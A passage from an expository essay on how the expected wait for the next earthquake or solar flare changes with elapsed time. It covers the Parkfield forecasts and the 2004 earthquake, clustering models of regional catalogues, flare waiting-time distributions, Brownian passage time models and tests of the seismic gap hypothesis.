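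Davis, Jackson and Kagan published the same results, a probability of about 34% for a magnitude 6 earthquake in the next five years, falling with every uneventful year after 1988. Their calculation was presumably very similar to this one. The 34% depends somewhat on the starting weights. Giving equal weight to each value of the logarithm of σ is just as defensible, but it makes very large spreads less plausible and raises the probability to 40%.

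They also made forecasts for two stretches of the southern San Andreas Fault. For the Coachella Valley, where the last major earthquake was around 1680, they gave a 9% chance of a large earthquake in the next 30 years. This was again much lower than earlier estimates, and they stressed that the uncertainties were large. For comparison, a constant rate that gave a 9% chance in 30 years would produce a large earthquake about every 320 years on average.

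At Pallett Creek, on the Mojave stretch of the fault, their method hardly changed the forecast. The record there held ten earthquakes, so the averages for the median and spread rested on more data. The drought was also only just approaching the mean interval, at 132 years since the great earthquake of 1857. In general, they found that the estimated risk begins to drop once the drought exceeds the estimated recurrence time, and that the effect is strongest for long droughts on faults with few recorded earthquakes.

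### The tail or the updating

Later authors disagreed about why the 1989 paper found that a longer wait since the last earthquake could mean a longer expected wait until the next. Sornette and Knopoff attribute the result to the lognormal distribution's long, unbounded tail and, "in part", to the small number of observations. Corral, in *Time-Decreasing Hazard and Increasing Time until the Next Earthquake*, attributes it to updating the estimates, which lengthened as the time without an earthquake grew. In his later survey, he again attributes the increase to updating and "not to an intrinsic property of the distribution".

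The Parkfield dates can distinguish between them if the updating is left out. Suppose a forecaster had fixed the median at 20.9 years and σ at 0.35 in 1966 and never revised them. Under a lognormal distribution, the expected remaining wait eventually starts to rise, but with these values it does so only about 40 years after the last earthquake, in late 2006. The hazard keeps rising until about year 45. This forecaster would have expected a further wait of 7.2 years in mid-1988 and 6.2 years at the lowest point, and would have given a higher probability of an earthquake with each year of the drought.

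| Five years starting in | Lognormal, estimates fixed | Lognormal, updated and averaged |
|---|---|---|
| mid-1988 | 47% | 34% |
| mid-1993 | 52% | 33% |
| mid-1998 | 54% | 29% |
| mid-2003 | 55% | 26% |

The falling probability after 1988 must therefore have come from learning. (The table gives probabilities because the averaged forecast has no finite expected wait. Very large spreads are unlikely, but they allow such long intervals that the mean is infinite.)

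A forecaster can also update the estimates each year but use only the best pair of median and spread. By maximum likelihood, the completed intervals give a median of 20.9 years and a spread of 0.31, slightly smaller than the usual sample value of 0.35. With the open interval included, the estimates had risen to 24.0 years and 0.42 by September 2004. The expected remaining wait falls until 1989, when it is 6.9 years, and then rises to 10.1. Updating therefore moves the turning point from 2006 to 1989, the year the question was posed in the paper.

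Sornette and Knopoff's explanation still deserves a separate test that changes the tail but keeps the updating. A Weibull distribution fitted to the same five intervals has an exponent of 3.8, which gives it a thin tail. If the estimates stay fixed, its expected remaining wait shrinks from 5.1 years in mid-1988 to 1.6 in September 2004. If they are updated yearly, the expected remaining wait falls to 4.2 years in about 1995, then grows to 5.5 by September 2004.

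Updating the parameter estimates can therefore make the expected remaining wait grow as time passes, even with a distribution for which it would never grow if the forecaster knew the parameters. The lognormal tail made the growth start about six years earlier and made it stronger. Corral has the better explanation for Parkfield, and Sornette and Knopoff's aside about the number of observations is more important than they suggested. Their main point would matter more for a fault with a long record, where the parameters are already well known.

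The same thing happens with another distribution and another fault. In *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities*, Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues (1999) examined the fault near Brigham City, Utah, where the latest of six dated earthquakes happened around 130 BC. An earlier study had put the mean interval at 1,282 years and the coefficient of variation at 0.11. When Ellsworth and colleagues included the open interval of more than 2,000 years since that earthquake, the mean rose to 1,476 years and the coefficient of variation to 0.31.

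### Estimates during the long quiet

The 1993 deadline passed without an earthquake, and so did the next eleven years. Ellsworth and colleagues compared the yearly probabilities that different groups had calculated for Parkfield. Nearly all agreed closely until about 1988, when the open interval (the time since the last earthquake) reached the mean interval, and then they diverged quickly. The groups used essentially the same six earthquake dates, so the differences came from their choice of distribution and how they treated the open interval.

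For 1999, Ellsworth and colleagues put the chance of an earthquake at between 1 in 13 and 1 in 10 a year. They used the Brownian passage time model, in which the hazard levels off during a long quiet period. Extending the averaged lognormal calculation to the same year gives about 7%, just below their range. Their upper figure came from a generic spread and a mean estimated without the open interval, and they thought it was still robust. They chose not to revise that figure to account for the long quiet period, and with a record this short it's hard to say they were wrong. Their simulations showed that three to ten events are too few to estimate the mean with much confidence, and the spread is even more uncertain.

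A memoryless process is a useful benchmark for all these figures. With five completed intervals and 22 quiet years, the formula for a Poisson process with an unknown rate gives a 17% chance of an earthquake in the five years from mid-1988. The 1989 method gave twice that. Davis, Jackson and Kagan's figure was low for its time but still implied that an earthquake was more likely than usual.

In *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, Kagan (1997) considered whether the regular pattern of earthquakes at Parkfield could be a product of selection. Someone who searches earthquake catalogues for regular sequences will find some even if every earthquake happens at random, and Parkfield had attracted attention because its sequence looked regular. He concluded that the data couldn't decisively rule this out. Assuming selection did explain the pattern,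 he used the fault's slip rate and the usual mix of earthquake sizes to calculate that the chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake in the area was less than 1% a year. He also warned that the Parkfield experiment could not settle the question for many decades.

The mechanical argument for an overdue earthquake also did badly. According to Scientific American, Murray and Segall used ground measurements to estimate how much strain the 1966 earthquake had released and how quickly it had built up again. By 1987 the fault had recovered all of it. If a fault breaks whenever it regains the strain it last released, they could say with 95% confidence that the next earthquake should have come long before they published. Bakun and Lindh had noticed in 1985 that this rule didn't fit the earlier record. The earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966 involved similar slip but came 12 and 32 years apart.

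### September 28, 2004

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on September 28, 2004, after an interval of 38.25 years, the longest on the Parkfield record. A dense network of instruments was already in place, but Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious precursors. They concluded that reliable short-term prediction was not yet achievable.

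In *Comparison with the forecast*, the California Integrated Seismic Network judged that the earthquake had met some parts of the 1985 forecast. It broke the same section of the fault and was about the expected size. But it started at the southeastern end and ran northwest, the reverse of the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, and it had no foreshock. The network said the timing had "clearly failed", but added that the earthquake wasn't late under newer models, which allow for much more irregular intervals.

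The timing can be used to compare the forecasts if each is stated as of mid-1988. The first row of the table uses the 1985 regression without adjustment, with its own margin of error. The last row uses the upper end of Kagan's range.

| Forecast as of mid-1988 | Earthquake within five years | Quiet until September 2004 | Earthquake in the year around September 28, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 regression, without 1934 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
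| Lognormal, estimates fixed | 47% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Lognormal, updated and averaged | 34% | 29% | 1.8% |
| Poisson process, rate learned from the record | 17% | 56% | 1.9% |
| Poisson process, 1% a year | 5% | 85% | 0.8% |

The last column matters most, because a good forecast should assign a high probability to what happened. The regression assigned the actual date about a fortieth of the probability that the 1989 method did, and its forecast was so confident that one earthquake is enough to discredit it.

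The 2004 Parkfield earthquake does little to separate the three forecasts in the middle of the table. They gave its actual date nearly equal probabilities, although they disagreed widely about the five years from 1988. Under the Poisson process, a long quiet was likely, but an earthquake was no more likely in 2004 than in any other year. Under the fixed lognormal, so long a quiet was unlikely, but if it did happen, an earthquake was likely to follow soon. These differences nearly cancel. The outcome therefore can't show whether the chance of an earthquake was falling after 1988, as the 1989 paper estimated, or rising. Finding out would take records from many faults that had gone a long time without an earthquake, or many centuries of records from Parkfield.

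The Coachella Valley forecast is even harder to judge. Its 30-year period ended around 2019, and Vasquez, writing in 2021, counted no major earthquake on California's three main faults since 1918. That outcome is consistent with the 9% forecast, but it would also have been likely under a forecast of 30%. The chance of no earthquake is 91% under the first and 70% under the second, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1.

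Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, criticized the 1985 forecast more harshly than the seismic network had. They argued that the 2004 earthquake did not match the forecast in character or timing, that the forecast was too vague to count as a prediction, and that an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely to occur by chance. They gave details with Geller in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884* (2012). A California network had recorded only two of the six earthquakes on which the forecast was based. Published descriptions of the expected seventh were so loose that any earthquake between magnitude 5.5 and 7.5 that broke more than 20 kilometres of fault would arguably have satisfied at least some of them. The earthquakes that instruments recorded in the Parkfield area from 1967 to 2005 followed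 the usual relation between the numbers of large and small ones, with no surplus at magnitude 6.

They make a strong case against the forecast but a weaker one for their alternative, that Parkfield is an ordinary stretch of fault whose earthquakes come at random. At a rate of 1% a year, the chance of three or more magnitude 6 earthquakes in the 82 years after the one in 1922 is only about 5%, and there were three. This suggests a higher rate, though not conclusively, because researchers chose Parkfield partly for its frequent earthquakes and because the 1966 shock had a local magnitude of only 5.6, which might put it below Kagan's threshold. A random process with a higher rate remains possible, and it has the best score in the table by a very small margin.

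### The next earthquake at Parkfield

The 2004 earthquake ended the open interval at 38 years. *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*, by González, Gómez and Pacheco, puts the new mean interval at 24.6 years and the coefficient of variation at 0.38. The first five intervals alone give a mean of 21.9 years and a coefficient of variation of 0.33. A forecaster who had included the open interval in the estimates before 2004 would already have made part of this adjustment.

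González and colleagues fitted five distributions to the six intervals, and all five described the record well. Around 2030, when the time since the last earthquake will reach the mean interval, they give yearly probabilities between 8.5% and 10%. By about 2041 the range widens to between 12% and 17%. After that the distributions diverge, with the Weibull probability climbing towards 100% and the lognormal probability starting to fall in 2053. The same three researchers tried another model in *The occupation of a box as a toy model*. It allows no earthquake for the first eight years after the previous one, and then gives a yearly probability that rises towards 11%.

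These forecasts hold the estimates fixed, which the 1989 paper argued against. In December 2026, Parkfield has gone 22 years without an earthquake, almost exactly as long as it had in 1988. A lognormal distribution with González and colleagues' values gives a 40% chance of an earthquake within five years. Averaging over the median and spread, with the method that reproduced the 34%, gives 29%. If no earthquake comes, the averaged figure will peak at about 30% around 2030 and then decline, more than two decades before the fixed lognormal's yearly probability starts to fall.

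The USGS is preparing for the next Parkfield earthquake without naming a date. *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (Hearn, 2026) notes only that the intervals have ranged from 12 to 38 years and that it is time to plan for another possible main shock. After an internal meeting in March 2026, the agency's earthquake programme listed questions about the next one, including whether it will slip in the same places as earlier ones. The immediate plans are to survey the ground in detail by laser, replace old analogue seismometers to record the southern end of the rupture, and install an accelerometer at Middle Mountain, near where instruments recorded extreme shaking in 2004. The agency also wants to keep its coverage at about the 2004 level, as far as its budget and staffing allow.

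## Regional earthquake records, where events cluster

Southern California has an earthquake of magnitude 2.5 or more every six hours on average, so seismologists can measure how the remaining wait changes with elapsed time instead of inferring it from a handful of dates, as at Parkfield. But a regional record covers many faults, and its earthquakes come in bursts because a large one sets off aftershocks, which are frequent at first and become rarer over the following weeks and years.

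The rate of earthquakes in a region therefore changes over time. Nobody can observe the rate directly, but a long gap suggests that it is low now, and a low rate means a longer wait on average. A long wait similarly suggested that one of the city's pumps was slow, but a pump stayed fast or slow for good, while a region can be busy one month and quiet the next.

### A hidden state behind each interval

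*Earthquake Forecasting Using Hidden Markov Models* (Chambers, Baglivo and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple model of this kind for southern California and western Nevada. Each interval between earthquakes belongs to one of two states, short or long, which the forecaster can't see. Within a state, intervals follow an exponential distribution. After each earthquake the state may change, with a probability that depends only on the current state.

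Let τᵢ be the mean interval in state i, and wᵢ(t) the chance that the current interval belongs to that state after a time t with no earthquake. As with the pumps, the quiet shifts these chances towards the long state, and the expected remaining wait is the average of the means weighted by them, m(t) = Σ wᵢ(t)τᵢ. With two states, differentiating gives

m′(t) = w₁(t)w₂(t)(τ₂ − τ₁)² / (τ₁τ₂).

Nothing on the right-hand side can be negative, so the expected remaining wait grows while both states are possible. With more states, the formula has one such term for each pair of states.

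Chambers and colleagues used 601 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more between 1932 and 1964 to estimate the means of two types of interval, 1.4 days for the short type and 21.1 days for the long type. The chance that the next interval is short is 45% after a short interval and 4% after a long one. Just after a short interval, the expected remaining wait is 0.446 × 1.4 + 0.554 × 21.1, or 12.3 days. It rises to 15.3 days after one quiet day and 20.6 after five, when the chance that the current interval is the short type has fallen to 3%. It can't exceed 21.1 days, the mean for the long type.

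The effect is usually much smaller than this. The estimates imply that only about one interval in 15 is short, so a forecaster who knows nothing about recent intervals expects to wait 19.8 days at first and 21.1 days after a long quiet period. Before fitting the model, Chambers and colleagues had removed foreshocks and aftershocks, which took out most of the clustering.

They tested the model on 9,693 days between 1982 and 2008. On the 9,000 days with the lowest forecasts, the average forecast chance of an earthquake within a day was 4.7%, and one occurred on 4.9% of those days. On the other 693 days, the average forecast was 6.7%, and an earthquake occurred on 5.9% of them. The forecasts were about right on average, but the difference between 4.9% and 5.9% could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the model can distinguish busy periods from quiet ones.

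Forecasts for 1964 to 2004 were too high because long intervals were much more common from 1964 to 1982 than in the years used to fit the model. A forecaster relying on the model would have expected the remaining wait to level off at 21 days, but the region had in effect entered a quieter state than either of the model's two.

The proof that the wait always grows also assumes that the state changes only when an earthquake happens. If a quiet spell can end between earthquakes, a long silence may mean that the spell is nearly over. In *Stationary Markovian Arrival Processes, Results and Open Problems*, Asanjarani and Nazarathy (2019) prove that the hazard still never rises with only two states, but they give a counterexample with four. The system in the counterexample cycles through the states in a fixed order, spending an average of one time unit in each. The event rate is 0.01 in two successive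 states and 1 in the next two. The hazard is 0.99 just after an event, falls to 0.33 after about two units of quiet, and then climbs to 0.39. The expected remaining wait grows from 1.98 units to 2.73, then falls to 2.57. A varying rate can therefore eventually shorten the expected remaining wait if quiet spells tend to have a typical length.

### Measuring the wait in earthquake catalogues

In a study published in 2005 and released as a preprint in 2003, Corral measured the hazard and the remaining wait in earthquake catalogues. He used two worldwide catalogues, covering 1897–1970 and 1973–2002, and regional ones for Southern California, Japan, New Zealand, the New Madrid area of the central United States, the Iberian Peninsula and the British Isles. He chose areas from 18 kilometres across to the whole globe and set minimum magnitudes between 1.5 and 7.5. He listed the intervals between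 successive earthquakes above the minimum, without distinguishing main shocks from aftershocks.

The rates ranged from about six earthquakes a year to one an hour. To compare them, Corral multiplied each interval by the mean rate of its record, which expresses the interval as a multiple of the mean. The rescaled records then fell close to a single curve. For intervals longer than a twentieth of the mean, a gamma distribution fitted it well, with a density proportional to

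x^(γ−1)e^(−x/a),

where x is the rescaled interval, the shape γ is 0.74 ± 0.05 and the scale a is 1.23 ± 0.15. If γ were 1, the intervals would be exponential. Because it is below 1, very short intervals are more common than in a Poisson process, and so are very long ones. The coefficient of variation is about 1.2. The hazard falls throughout and approaches 1/a, so the remaining wait grows and approaches a, or 1.23 mean intervals.

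This growth might be an artifact of the fitted curve, so Corral also calculated the hazard and the expected remaining wait directly from the lists of intervals, by counting and averaging as in the air-conditioning example. The hazard still fell and the remaining wait still grew, and both stayed close to the fitted curves.

His example is earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more anywhere in the world, which happen about six times a year. Just after one, the expected wait for the next is about 2 months. After two months without one, the expected remaining wait is 2.2 months, and after a full quiet year it is 2.4 months. It eventually levels off at about 2.5 months. The hazard drops from 0.7 a month just after an earthquake to 0.5 after two quiet months and 0.4 after a quiet year.

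The figure for a quiet year comes from the fitted curve, in which only about one interval in 250 lasts a year. At six earthquakes a year, that is one such interval in about 40 years. Corral acknowledges that the errors are large at long elapsed times, where he plotted averages of as few as three intervals.

### Aftershocks and steady periods

The study counts aftershocks, so the falling hazard may reflect only the clustering of earthquakes after a large one, which seismologists have known about for more than a century. Corral partly addressed this by choosing periods when the overall rate was steady and no large aftershock sequence dominated, and Corral's 2005 abstract limits the claim to "the stationary case". These periods still contain many small, overlapping aftershock sequences.

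Corral's later survey gives figures for Southern California with and without this selection. The table compares them with figures for the main shocks that Chambers and colleagues studied in roughly the same area.

| Record | Mean interval | Remaining wait after a very long quiet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more, 1984–2002 | 6 hours | 19 hours | 3 |
| The same, steady periods only | 14 hours | 19 hours | 1.4 |
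| Main shocks of magnitude 4 or more, 1932–1964 | 19.8 days | 21.1 days | 1.07 |

The steady periods make up about half of the 19 years but contain fewer than a quarter of the earthquakes. Using only these periods more than doubles the mean interval, but it hardly changes the expected remaining wait after a long quiet, because by then the large aftershock sequences have died down in either record. It therefore makes the growth in the expected remaining wait look smaller than it is in the full record. Removing the aftershocks altogether nearly eliminates this growth, which suggests that clustering is the main cause.

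Corral also studied the earthquakes that followed the magnitude 7.3 Landers earthquake of 1992, in the California desert. He multiplied each interval by the earthquake rate at that moment instead of the mean rate, which removes the overall decline in activity. The rescaled intervals matched the gamma curve from the steady periods, probably because large aftershocks set off aftershocks of their own. If the overall decline were the only source of clustering, the intervals would have followed an exponential distribution.

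### Background earthquakes and their aftershocks

Corral saw the shared curve as a universal law, the same for every region and minimum magnitude. Molchan, in *Interevent time distribution in seismicity*, proved that a truly universal law can't have this shape. Suppose that two regions have independent earthquakes at rates λ₁ and λ₂. The chance that both stay quiet for a time t is the product of their separate chances. If one function q, rescaled by the rate, gives the chance of quiet in each region and in the two combined, then

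q((λ₁ + λ₂)t) = q(λ₁t)q(λ₂t).

Under mild conditions, only an exponential function satisfies this, and exponentially distributed intervals would make the expected remaining wait constant. The measured intervals aren't exponential, so the curve must vary between regions, even if only slightly.

Molchan also proposes an explanation for the levelling off, in which main shocks form a Poisson process and each brings a cluster of aftershocks. After a long enough quiet, the earlier clusters have ended, so the next event will be a main shock and the remaining wait averages the mean time between main shocks. In this model, main shocks make up 1/a of all earthquakes, or 81% for Corral's value of 1.23. Molchan doubts that this share is the same everywhere, since it is 60% for Italian earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more. With that share, the remaining wait would level off at about 1.7 mean intervals.

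Saichev and Sornette, in *"Universal" Distribution of Inter-Earthquake Times Explained*, reproduced Corral's curves with a standard model called ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence). Background earthquakes arrive as a Poisson process, and every earthquake, large or small, can trigger others. They derive the chance that a period of length t contains no earthquake. The remaining wait is the reciprocal of the rate at which this chance shrinks, which works out as

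m(t) = (mean interval) / [(1 − n) + n(c/t)^θ].

Here n is the share of earthquakes that others triggered, c is a time of about ten seconds, and θ sets how quickly triggering dies away. The formula holds when t is much longer than c. As the quiet continues, the influence of past earthquakes fades and the remaining wait grows, but slowly, because θ is only 0.03 in their fit. With n = 0.9 and a mean interval of one day, the remaining wait is 1.17 days after a quiet hour, 1.27 days after a quiet day, and 1.35 days after ten quiet days.

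The small θ also explains why different catalogues look alike. Raising the minimum magnitude by six units makes earthquakes a million times rarer, but the factor through which this rarity affects the distribution of intervals falls only from 1 to 0.66. Saichev and Sornette conclude that the universality is approximate and that the intervals contain no information beyond the known laws for earthquake sizes and aftershocks.

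Saichev and Sornette's fit implies a very different limit to the growth than Molchan's reading does. Molchan infers from Corral's curve that 81% of earthquakes are main shocks, while Saichev and Sornette match the curve with only 10% background earthquakes. In their model, the expected remaining wait would eventually approach ten mean intervals, but far too slowly for any record to show it. Corral's measurements are therefore good evidence that the expected remaining wait grows, and that it grows slowly after a long quiet period, but they can't establish its final level.

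In *Origin and Nonuniversality of the Earthquake Interevent Time Distribution*, Touati, Naylor and Main (2009) simulated the same model, so they knew what had triggered each earthquake. This let them separate intervals within one aftershock sequence, which were mostly short, from intervals between unrelated earthquakes, which were exponentially distributed and mostly longer. The overall distribution was a mixture of the two. The longer the current interval has lasted, the more likely it is to be one between unrelated earthquakes, so the expected remaining wait grows.

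The balance between the two kinds depends on the size of the region. In a large region, many sequences run at once, so an unrelated earthquake often interrupts a sequence before its next aftershock, and the intervals look more like those of a Poisson process. Touati and colleagues ran eleven simulations with background rates from less than one a year to 91 a day, and the rescaled intervals did not fall on one curve. In simulations based on the earthquakes around L'Aquila, Italy, in *Earthquake Forecasting with ETAS.inlabru* (2025), the intervals also approach an exponential distribution as the background rate rises.

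Touati and colleagues argue that Corral's curve looked universal because he filtered out the busiest aftershock sequences by selecting steady periods and leaving out the shortest intervals. This seriously weakens the case for a universal law, but not for the growing wait, which is stronger in the unfiltered Southern California record. *Multiple-time scaling and universal behaviour of the earthquake inter-event time distribution* (Bottiglieri, 2010) defends universality by rescaling with four characteristic times instead of one. This claim is much weaker than Corral's, since a forecaster would have to know all four times for each region.

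### Solar flares

The changing rate is easier to see in solar flares, which are sudden releases of magnetic energy in the Sun's atmosphere. Flares are far more common near the peak of the Sun's 11-year cycle than near its minimum. In *The Origin of the Solar Flare Waiting-Time Distribution*, Wheatland studied 32,563 flares that satellites recorded in X-rays from 1975 to 1999. For waits of more than ten hours, the density of the intervals fell roughly as the power law t^(−2.16). Other researchers had taken such a tail as evidence that flares are not independent.

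Wheatland showed that independent flares could produce it if their rate varied. He divided the 25 years into 390 blocks, within each of which the flares were consistent with a constant rate. The share of time that the Sun spent at each rate roughly followed an exponential distribution, with a mean λ₀ of about 0.15 flares an hour. Allowing for the extra intervals that busy blocks contribute, the average over all the rates gives

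S(t) = 1/(1 + λ₀t)² and m(t) = t + 1/λ₀.

The expected remaining wait is the elapsed time plus the mean interval. It is 6.7 hours just after a flare, 16.7 hours after ten quiet hours, and 30.7 hours after a quiet day. It grows much faster than in the earthquake catalogues because the Sun's flare rate varies so much and can fall close to zero.

Wheatland's formula fits only approximately. Its density falls as t^(−3) at long times, more steeply than the observed t^(−2.16), and he attributes the difference to how much time the Sun spends at very low flare rates. The exponent has a large effect on forecasts. If the density falls as t^(−α), the expected remaining wait after a long quiet period of length t is about t/(α − 2), so another quiet hour adds one hour to the expected wait when α is 3 but about six when α is 2.16.

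*The Poissonian Origin of Power Laws in Solar Flare Waiting Time Distributions* (Aschwanden, Johnson and Nurhan, 2021) derives the exponent α from the shape of the solar cycle. If the flare rate rises from zero as the pth power of time and falls in the same way, then α = 2 + 1/p, and the expected remaining wait after a long quiet period is about p times the elapsed time. A larger p means the Sun spends more of the cycle with hardly any flares. For p of 2 or more, the paper's simulations give exponents between 2 and 2.5, and the observed values for flares and related eruptions are between about 2.1 and 2.4.

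These calculations treat the rate as constant during each wait. That is reasonable for a gap of a few days but not for one long enough for the solar cycle to progress, so the expected remaining wait can't keep growing forever. The calculations are also for a forecaster who ignores the cycle. Someone who knows the Sun is near its minimum already has a good idea of the rate, so another quiet day should change their forecast much less.

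Recent observations suggest that a varying rate is only part of the explanation. Satellites near Earth miss flares on the far side of the Sun. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Waiting time distribution of solar flares from a global perspective*, added data from Solar Orbiter, a spacecraft that was behind the Sun in the spring of 2024, and counted 2,044 flares in two months. Far-side flares filled in many of the gaps longer than about three hours, and α rose above 3. Some of the long waits in older records therefore probably included flares that the satellites missed. The comparison with Wheatland's 25 years is inexact because two months are too short to include the changes in rate over a solar cycle.

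Zhang and colleagues also tested whether flares behave like a Poisson process over short periods, even if their rate changes over longer ones. For each flare, they compared the gap to its nearest neighbour with the next gap in the same direction. The whole-Sun record failed the test, while the records of two individual active regions (areas of strong magnetic field) passed. The researchers suggest that magnetic connections between distant regions may play a part, so that one region's flares affect another's.

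The argument that a late event is overdue can also be made about solar flares. Magnetic energy builds up in an active region between flares, much as strain builds on a fault. If a region flared whenever its energy reached a fixed limit, a longer wait should follow a larger flare, because a larger flare uses up more energy. Carlin, Melatos and Wheatland (2023), in *A statistical search for a uniform trigger threshold in solar flares*, looked for this pattern in satellite records going back to 1975 and found it broadly absent. Energy may still build up before each flare, but the pattern could be hidden if the limit or the energy supply varies, or if the catalogues miss too many flares.

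## Single faults, where strain builds up

A regional catalogue pools many faults, so the expected remaining wait can grow in the pool while it shrinks on each fault, just as a pool of machines that all wear out can have a falling hazard. The wait on a single fault should shrink because strain builds up between earthquakes. The plates keep moving while friction locks the fault between them, so the rock on either side bends. Eventually the fault slips, the rock springs back, and strain starts to build again.

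Harry Fielding Reid developed this theory, called *elastic rebound*, after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. Ellsworth and colleagues quote his conclusion that "a very long time" would probably pass before the next important earthquake there, because the strain behind the last one had probably taken 100 years to build up.

Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, point out that Reid made two separate claims. The first is that earthquakes release strain that has built up slowly, and the second is that they therefore come at fairly regular intervals. Reid left out the second claim when he restated the theory in 1911. Jackson and Kagan (2011), in *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps*, call the first claim "virtually unassailable" but reject simple versions of the second.

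Steady loading produces regular earthquakes only if the fault always breaks at the same stress and always drops back to the same level. If it always breaks at the same stress but drops by varying amounts, a long wait should follow a large earthquake. If it always drops to the same level but breaks at varying stresses, a long wait should end in a large earthquake, but nobody can predict how long the wait will be. Stein (2026), in *Is Southern California’s Cajon Pass an ‘earthquake gate’ ready to open?*, writes that abundant evidence now contradicts both patterns, perhaps because faults disturb one another.

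### Steady loading with noise

The Brownian passage time model, which Ellsworth and colleagues brought into earthquake forecasting in 1999, combines steady loading with random disturbances. It works as follows. Just after an earthquake the load on the fault, Y, is zero. Plate motion raises it at a constant rate r, and disturbances push it up or down at random, so that after a time t

Y(t) = rt + δW(t).

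Here W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and δ sets the size of the disturbances. The fault breaks when the load first reaches a fixed threshold F. The load then drops back to zero and the process starts afresh, so this is a renewal process. The mean interval μ and the coefficient of variation α are

μ = F/r and α = δ/√(Fr).

The intervals have the density

p(t) = √(μ / (2πα²t³)) · exp(−(t − μ)² / (2α²μt)).

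The hazard starts at zero because the load can't reach the threshold instantly. It rises to a peak, which *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes* (Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg, 2002) places near the mean interval, then declines to a constant level of 1/(2μα²). When t is much larger than μ, the exponent in the density is close to −t/(2μα²) plus a constant, so the tail falls off like that of an exponential distribution with mean 2μα². After a long quiet, the expected remaining wait therefore tends to 2μα².

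For α = 0.5 this is half the mean interval. Ellsworth and colleagues give 2μ for this case at one point, but that contradicts both their formula and their statement that the hazard is about 2/μ at all times beyond the mean.

The hazard stops rising even though the loading never stops, because the forecaster can't see the load. If a fault is still quiet long after the mean interval, disturbances have probably been holding its load down. Matthews and colleagues show that the distance left to the threshold settles into a fixed distribution, whose mean is 2α² times the full climb from zero to F. With α = 0.5, a fault that has been quiet for a very long time is on average only half loaded, and plate motion needs half a mean interval to supply the rest.

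The table shows the remaining wait for a mean interval of 100 years.

| Coefficient of variation | Just after an earthquake | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 years | 57 years | 47 years | 44 years | 50 years |
| 0.71 | 100 years | 69 years | 69 years | 74 years | 100 years |
| 1 | 100 years | 89 years | 101 years | 119 years | 200 years |

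In every row the expected wait first falls and later grows. With α = 0.5 the growth is too small to matter, from a low of 44 years to 50. Only when α is above 1/√2, or about 0.71, does the expected wait after a long enough quiet period become longer than it was on the day after the last earthquake.

The results for large α are hard to take literally. With α = 1, the load on a fault after a very long quiet period would be lower than it was just after the last earthquake, by as much as the load normally rises between earthquakes, even though plate motion had been loading the fault throughout. Ellsworth and colleagues acknowledge that measured strain builds up much more smoothly than a random walk. They treat Y as a formal quantity that also represents changes in the fault's strength and uneven stress on it.

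To estimate α, they collected 37 series of repeated earthquakes, from barely detectable tremors to a magnitude 9.2. The mean α was 0.44, and they suggested 0.5 as a working value for all faults. In the 27 series with accurate dates, none of the 147 intervals was shorter than a quarter of the estimated mean, whereas a Poisson process would have produced about 32 that short. This is strong evidence that an earthquake makes a similar one less likely for a while, at least for the small repeating earthquakes that make up most of the collection. Three series from the San Andreas Fault near Los Angeles were much less regular, with α values of 0.71, 0.96 and 0.97.

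### Testing the seismic gap hypothesis

One fault rarely produces enough large earthquakes for a test, so Kagan and Jackson studied the whole Pacific rim. In 1979 McCann and colleagues had divided its plate boundaries into zones and rated the hazard in each largely by the time since its last large earthquake, with the zones that had been quiet longest rated highest. More than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more struck in the next ten years. Kagan and Jackson found that the hazard was higher than usual where earthquakes had struck recently, and that zones that had been quiet for decades mostly stayed quiet.

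Defenders of the forecast replied that it was meant for earthquakes of at least magnitude 7.5. Rong and colleagues repeated the test with twenty years of data, using minimum magnitudes of both 7 and 7.5. About 48% of the orange (middle-rated) and green zones had an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, but only four or five of the 17 red zones did, depending on the catalogue. If red zones had been one and a half times as likely as orange ones to have such an earthquake, the chance of so few red zones having one would have been about 0.03%. For magnitude 7.5 or more, the corresponding chance was 2%.

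These results are strong evidence against the map, but they don't show that the hazard on any one fault falls with time. The zones that have been quiet longest are likely to include a disproportionate number where earthquakes are infrequent, so the hazard could fall with time in the pooled data even if it rose in every zone.

Nishenko's revised forecast, published in 1991, is less open to this objection because it used an estimated mean interval for each zone. It implied that more than 17 of 98 zones would have their expected earthquake within ten years. Only five did, while a Poisson model that Rong and colleagues built from earlier earthquakes predicted 3.3. They suggest that Nishenko may have badly underestimated the intervals, which could make a forecast fail even if the hazard does rise with time. But even when the required magnitudes were lowered by half a unit, which brought the total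 into line with the forecast, the forecast did worse than the Poisson model, so it was also poor at identifying which zones would have earthquakes.

A similar forecast for Mexico did no better. It gave each of four segments of the coast at least a 70% chance of a large earthquake in the twenty years after 1986. *A Test of the Earthquake Gap Hypothesis in Mexico* (2023) reports that none of the four had one, while a magnitude 8.0 earthquake struck a segment that had been given a chance below 16%. If the probabilities had been right and the segments independent, the chance of no large earthquake in any of the four would have been less than 1%.

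### What longer records show

Trenches dug across a fault give a more direct test because they can reveal earthquakes from thousands of years ago. Oskin, Usher and Scharer (2025), in *Time-Dependent Earthquake Hazard Constraints from a California-Wide Paleoseismic Database*, compiled 34 such records. Weibull distributions were a good fit for the records with at least ten earthquakes. The hazard rose as a power of the time since the last earthquake, with an exponent that was typically one or less.

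That exponent applies to the hazard and equals k − 1, where k is the exponent in the Weibull survival function. So k is between 1 and 2, and the expected remaining wait keeps falling as time passes. But Oskin and colleagues don't think the result confirms elastic rebound. Under that theory, a fault that has just released its strain should stay safe for a while and become dangerous late. With an exponent below one, the hazard rises fastest right after the earthquake and more slowly from then on.

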